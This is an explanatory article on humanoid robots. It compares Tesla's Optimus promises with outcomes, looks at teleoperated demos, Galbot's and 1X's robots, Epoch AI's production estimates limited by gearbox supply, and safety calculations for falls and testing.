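Musk announced Tesla's Optimus robot in August 2021, with a person in a skintight suit standing in for it. In January 2022, he said on an earnings call that Optimus could help with the American labour shortage (Barrett, 2022, *Elon Musk says Tesla’s Optimus robots can help solve the U.S. labor*). Tesla showed an early prototype that autumn, which drew cheers from the crowd but not from AI experts (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd*).

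From 2024, Musk's statements included dates and numbers. Morris (2024) covers his promises from April and July of that year, and Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) lists several others.

| Date | What Musk or Tesla said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots will work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and deliveries to other companies will begin in 2025 | Musk postponed both in July |
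| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots will work in the factories by 2025 | In January 2026 Tesla was still not using them "in a material way" |
| July 2024 | Tesla will make a few "genuinely useful" robots for itself in 2025 and, hopefully, many for other companies in 2026 | No deliveries to other companies by December 2026 |
| January 2025 | Tesla plans to build about 10,000 robots in 2025, and several thousand will be doing useful things by the end of the year | Electrek found no evidence that it had built even hundreds |
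| January 2026 | Tesla will unveil a third version by March and start production by the end of the year | In April Musk moved the unveiling to about the middle of the year |
| April 2026 | Production will start in late July or August, at a rate nobody can predict | On 21 October Tesla reported that production had started, but gave no number |
| October 2026 | Output will reach 20,000 a week in a year or slightly more, and other companies will get robots around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
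| December 2026 | Tesla will make a useful robot at scale around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk made the January 2026 admission when asked how many robots were doing production work. He gave no number, but said that Optimus was still in the research phase and had done "some basic tasks in the factory". Electrek took this to mean that no robot was doing useful work. Musk's answer is consistent with a few robots doing so, but not several thousand. Two months later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, still wrote that Optimus was logging paid hours in Tesla's factories, so a reader could easily have thought the promise had been kept.

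In April 2024, Tesla was supposed to begin delivering Optimus to other companies in 2025. In December 2026, 32 months later, those deliveries are still about a year away. Sales to households have been delayed too. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said Tesla would sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027 (Visconti, *From Cybercab to Optimus*, 2026). By October, he expected the first customers to be industrial companies and households to follow over time (cash.ch, *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*, 2026).

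Tesla has made some progress toward producing its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the company cleared a car production line in Fremont, California, in 46 days to make room for Optimus, and it describes the robots now coming off the new line as its first of production quality. But Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) found neither a price nor a count of finished robots in the company's documents as of early November, and the start of production alone does not show how many Tesla is making.

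Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of its first robots in an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and record data for the next version of the model. If 10,000 robots practised for eight hours a day, they would record about 29 million hours a year, nearly three times the 10 million hours that Nomura and a Chinese institute think robots need. But an hour of a robot practising clumsily is probably worth less than an hour of a skilled person demonstrating. Tesla could also build 20,000 robots under this plan without any of them doing paid work.

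### Who was serving the drinks

In October 2024, several Optimus robots served drinks to guests at the launch of Tesla's Cybercab taxi. "The Optimus robots will walk among you," Musk told them. According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that people were controlling the robots remotely, because Tesla's hardware was good enough to tend bar but its software was not.

Typically, the operator wears a virtual reality headset showing the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's movements. The party therefore gave guests decent evidence about the motors and hands of Tesla's Optimus robots, but almost none about what the robots could do by themselves.

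Musk's remark about the robots walking among the guests was true whether they were autonomous or remotely operated. Spectators usually can't tell the difference unless something goes wrong. *Tesla Aktie* (2026) reports that an Optimus fell backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, and that its hand movements during the fall started an argument about whether someone had been controlling it.

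### A pharmacy robot and a household robot

The Chinese company Galbot has put robots to work in a pharmaceutical warehouse. In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched one take boxes off a shelf and put them one at a time into a chute for delivery workers. It took around 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot said its newer robots were twice as fast, which would be about 180 items an hour.

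A robot that works through the night may be worth having even at 90 items an hour. A bigger drawback is that Galbot had to train the robot for every new item in the warehouse, while a new employee who can pick up one box of tablets can pick up the next brand too. Understanding AI points out that when a single task justifies this much effort, companies have mostly automated it already with ordinary machines.

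Computer Weekly's *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* reports Galbot's claim that it has more than 1,000 robots in Chinese shops, warehouses and pharmacy chains. Galbot's chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, admits that the robots struggle in unfamiliar settings, so the company is starting with fairly orderly places. This is a sensible way to get robots into use, but it postpones the problem of working in unfamiliar settings, which a household robot has to solve from its first day.

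The American-Norwegian company 1X is trying to sell a home robot straight away. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) says it sold its entire first year's production of over 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. But customers could reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. If all of them did so, 1X took about $2 million in deposits for robots worth $200 million, and many of those customers may cancel.

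In April 2026, 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, that could build 10,000 robots a year. The first robots went to the company's own laboratory and to internal tests in homes. In July, American customers were still waiting for their robots, which 1X planned to deliver at the end of the year, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

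The Wall Street Journal spent a day with 1X's robot NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025. A person in a headset controlled everything the robot did. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously by the end of 2026, though not very well at first. If NEO doesn't know a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee takes control and teaches it. The employee can then see inside the owner's home, so 1X lets owners blur people's faces and mark areas off limits.

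Teaching a robot through remote help is reasonable, but relying on that help for daily operation is expensive. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours of help, or less than an hour a day, even if the robot itself cost nothing. 1X can make money only if NEO soon needs much less help than it did when the Journal's reporter saw it. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) similarly argues that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control force but still need reliable software.

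Neither Galbot nor 1X has shown a robot that can do unfamiliar work in an unfamiliar place without help. Galbot works around this by limiting what its robot has to handle, while 1X offers a wide range of chores and has a person step in when the robot can't do one.

Denain and Rivière say that most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. But Agility Robotics' Digit works in customers' warehouses, and Figure has a trial at BMW, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Sales figures alone can't show that robots are becoming useful, because they include robots bought for research or marketing.

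### From 16,000 robots to millions

If a company solved all this and had a robot that could do most manual work, it could copy the software in hours, but someone would still have to make the motors and assemble the robots. Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI estimates how long that would take.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. If that continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust this trend much, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from half a million to a million, and because demand from laboratories and marketing departments is weak evidence of demand from employers. They have more confidence in the figures for four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and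 security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of those in 2025, and output has been doubling every ten months.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives a more recent projection of around 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. Doubling every six months would have given only 64,000. If the projection is right, growth has sped up, but shipment numbers still don't show what the robots are doing.

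Most parts would not hold production back. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, for example, so even a million humanoids would need only a tiny share. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's typical design needs six of a kind called planetary reducers, and factories make about three million of these a year:

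3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 robots a year

A second kind of reducer also limits production to about half a million robots a year, because the design needs four of them and the world makes about two million a year. That would be about 30 times the output of 2025. The calculation assumes that every one of these reducers goes into a humanoid, but makers of other machines need them too. More complicated hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if most companies copied that, Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The extra ones would be small, so they would put pressure mainly on other suppliers.

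This makes Musk's target look very ambitious. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would make about a million a year. With Denain and Rivière's design, it would need six million planetary reducers a year, twice current world output. Tesla may use different parts, and in September it approved three suppliers for mass production. Reducers are also easier to make than computer chips, so suppliers can expand. But based on current plans, Denain and Rivière expect world output to reach only about twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, though they consider these figures a minimum.

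### A surge in demand at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become useful enough to set off a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They assume growth in humanoid production slows before then to a doubling every nine months, which would bring output to about 200,000 a year.

They first compare this with earlier emergencies. When the Second World War began, for instance, American production of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. A doubling every nine months is about 2.5-fold a year, so the surge would raise it to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years:

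200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates are lower when they account for how quickly companies could build the factories and make the reducers. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although a company could convert an old car plant in six to ten months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building capacity.

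| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible, if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, and probably with simple hands |

Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Billions of people do physical work, and at that rate it would take a century to make one billion robots. Production would presumably keep growing, but robots could be good enough for most manual jobs years before there were enough of them to do those jobs.

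The scenario's largest omission is robots building robots. Denain and Rivière left it out because it would matter only once many capable robots were already at work, but they expect it to speed up the expansion after the first few waves. They estimate that the 20 factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, so each worker would turn out at least 80 robots a year. Replacing so few workers with humanoids would probably save little time. Robots would make more difference if they could build factories faster or run the plants that make reducers. The report also assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion, which could go faster than projected if a much more capable AI could plan the supply chain better.

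Bank of America forecasts that 1.2 million humanoid robots will ship in 2030 and that there will be 3 billion worldwide by 2060, according to Lichtenberg. Like other investment banks, it can earn fees when robot companies raise money.

### Falling, pushing and proving it

Even a useful, widely available robot has to be safe to stand next to. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, like missing a cup by a centimetre, but a hospital can't know in advance which ones won't be.

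Walking robots have a particular problem with emergency stops. If a robot on wheels is about to hit someone, cutting the power usually makes it safer. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so if someone cuts it, the robot may fall on the person it was about to hit. NEO is light for a humanoid, at about 30 kg, and stands about 1.68 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the energy is:

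30 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules

The falling robot lands with the same energy as a 12 kg sack dropped from two metres. An adult might only be bruised, but a toddler or a frail older person might be seriously injured. A robot twice as heavy would land with twice the energy. Makers can reduce the risk with lighter bodies, padding or a wide wheeled base, though a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

Force is hard to limit without making the robot less useful. SlashGear says that NEO can lift about 70 kg and that the synthetic tendons moving its joints limit how much force it can exert by accident. But an arm that can lift 70 kg can also injure someone, and a limit low enough to protect a child's fingers would stop the robot from moving a sofa. The robot therefore has to detect what it is touching, so safety also depends on solving the problem of touch. Moving slowly helps too, since halving an arm's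 speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. However, the robots in Holson's challenge were already much slower than people.

Makers then have to prove to customers and regulators that their robots work. At a conference in Singapore, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo suggested that Japan and Singapore could help shape global safety standards for such robots, Computer Weekly reports. This implies that companies don't yet have a settled set of tests to pass.

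Testing could take a long time. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a robot seriously hurts someone less than once in a million hours. If the robots run for n hours without such an accident, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about three million hours without one. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total. If the company then changed the software, as robot companies often do, it might have to repeat some of the test. This standard isn't very strict, since ten million robots that only just met it would seriously hurt about 80 people a day if each worked eight hours.

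Testing can begin while the factories are being built, so these delays may overlap. The delays also depend on where the robot works. A factory can keep people away from a robot or train them to work near it, whereas a home has children, pets and visitors. Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years but to give general help at home only in 10 to 15 years. Asséo helps sell robots in Europe, so he has little reason to exaggerate the delay. Part of the difference is due to how much homes vary, rather than to safety.

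Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots to be part of people's daily lives in five to ten years. Two years ago he would have said maybe ten years, and three years ago, probably not in his lifetime.
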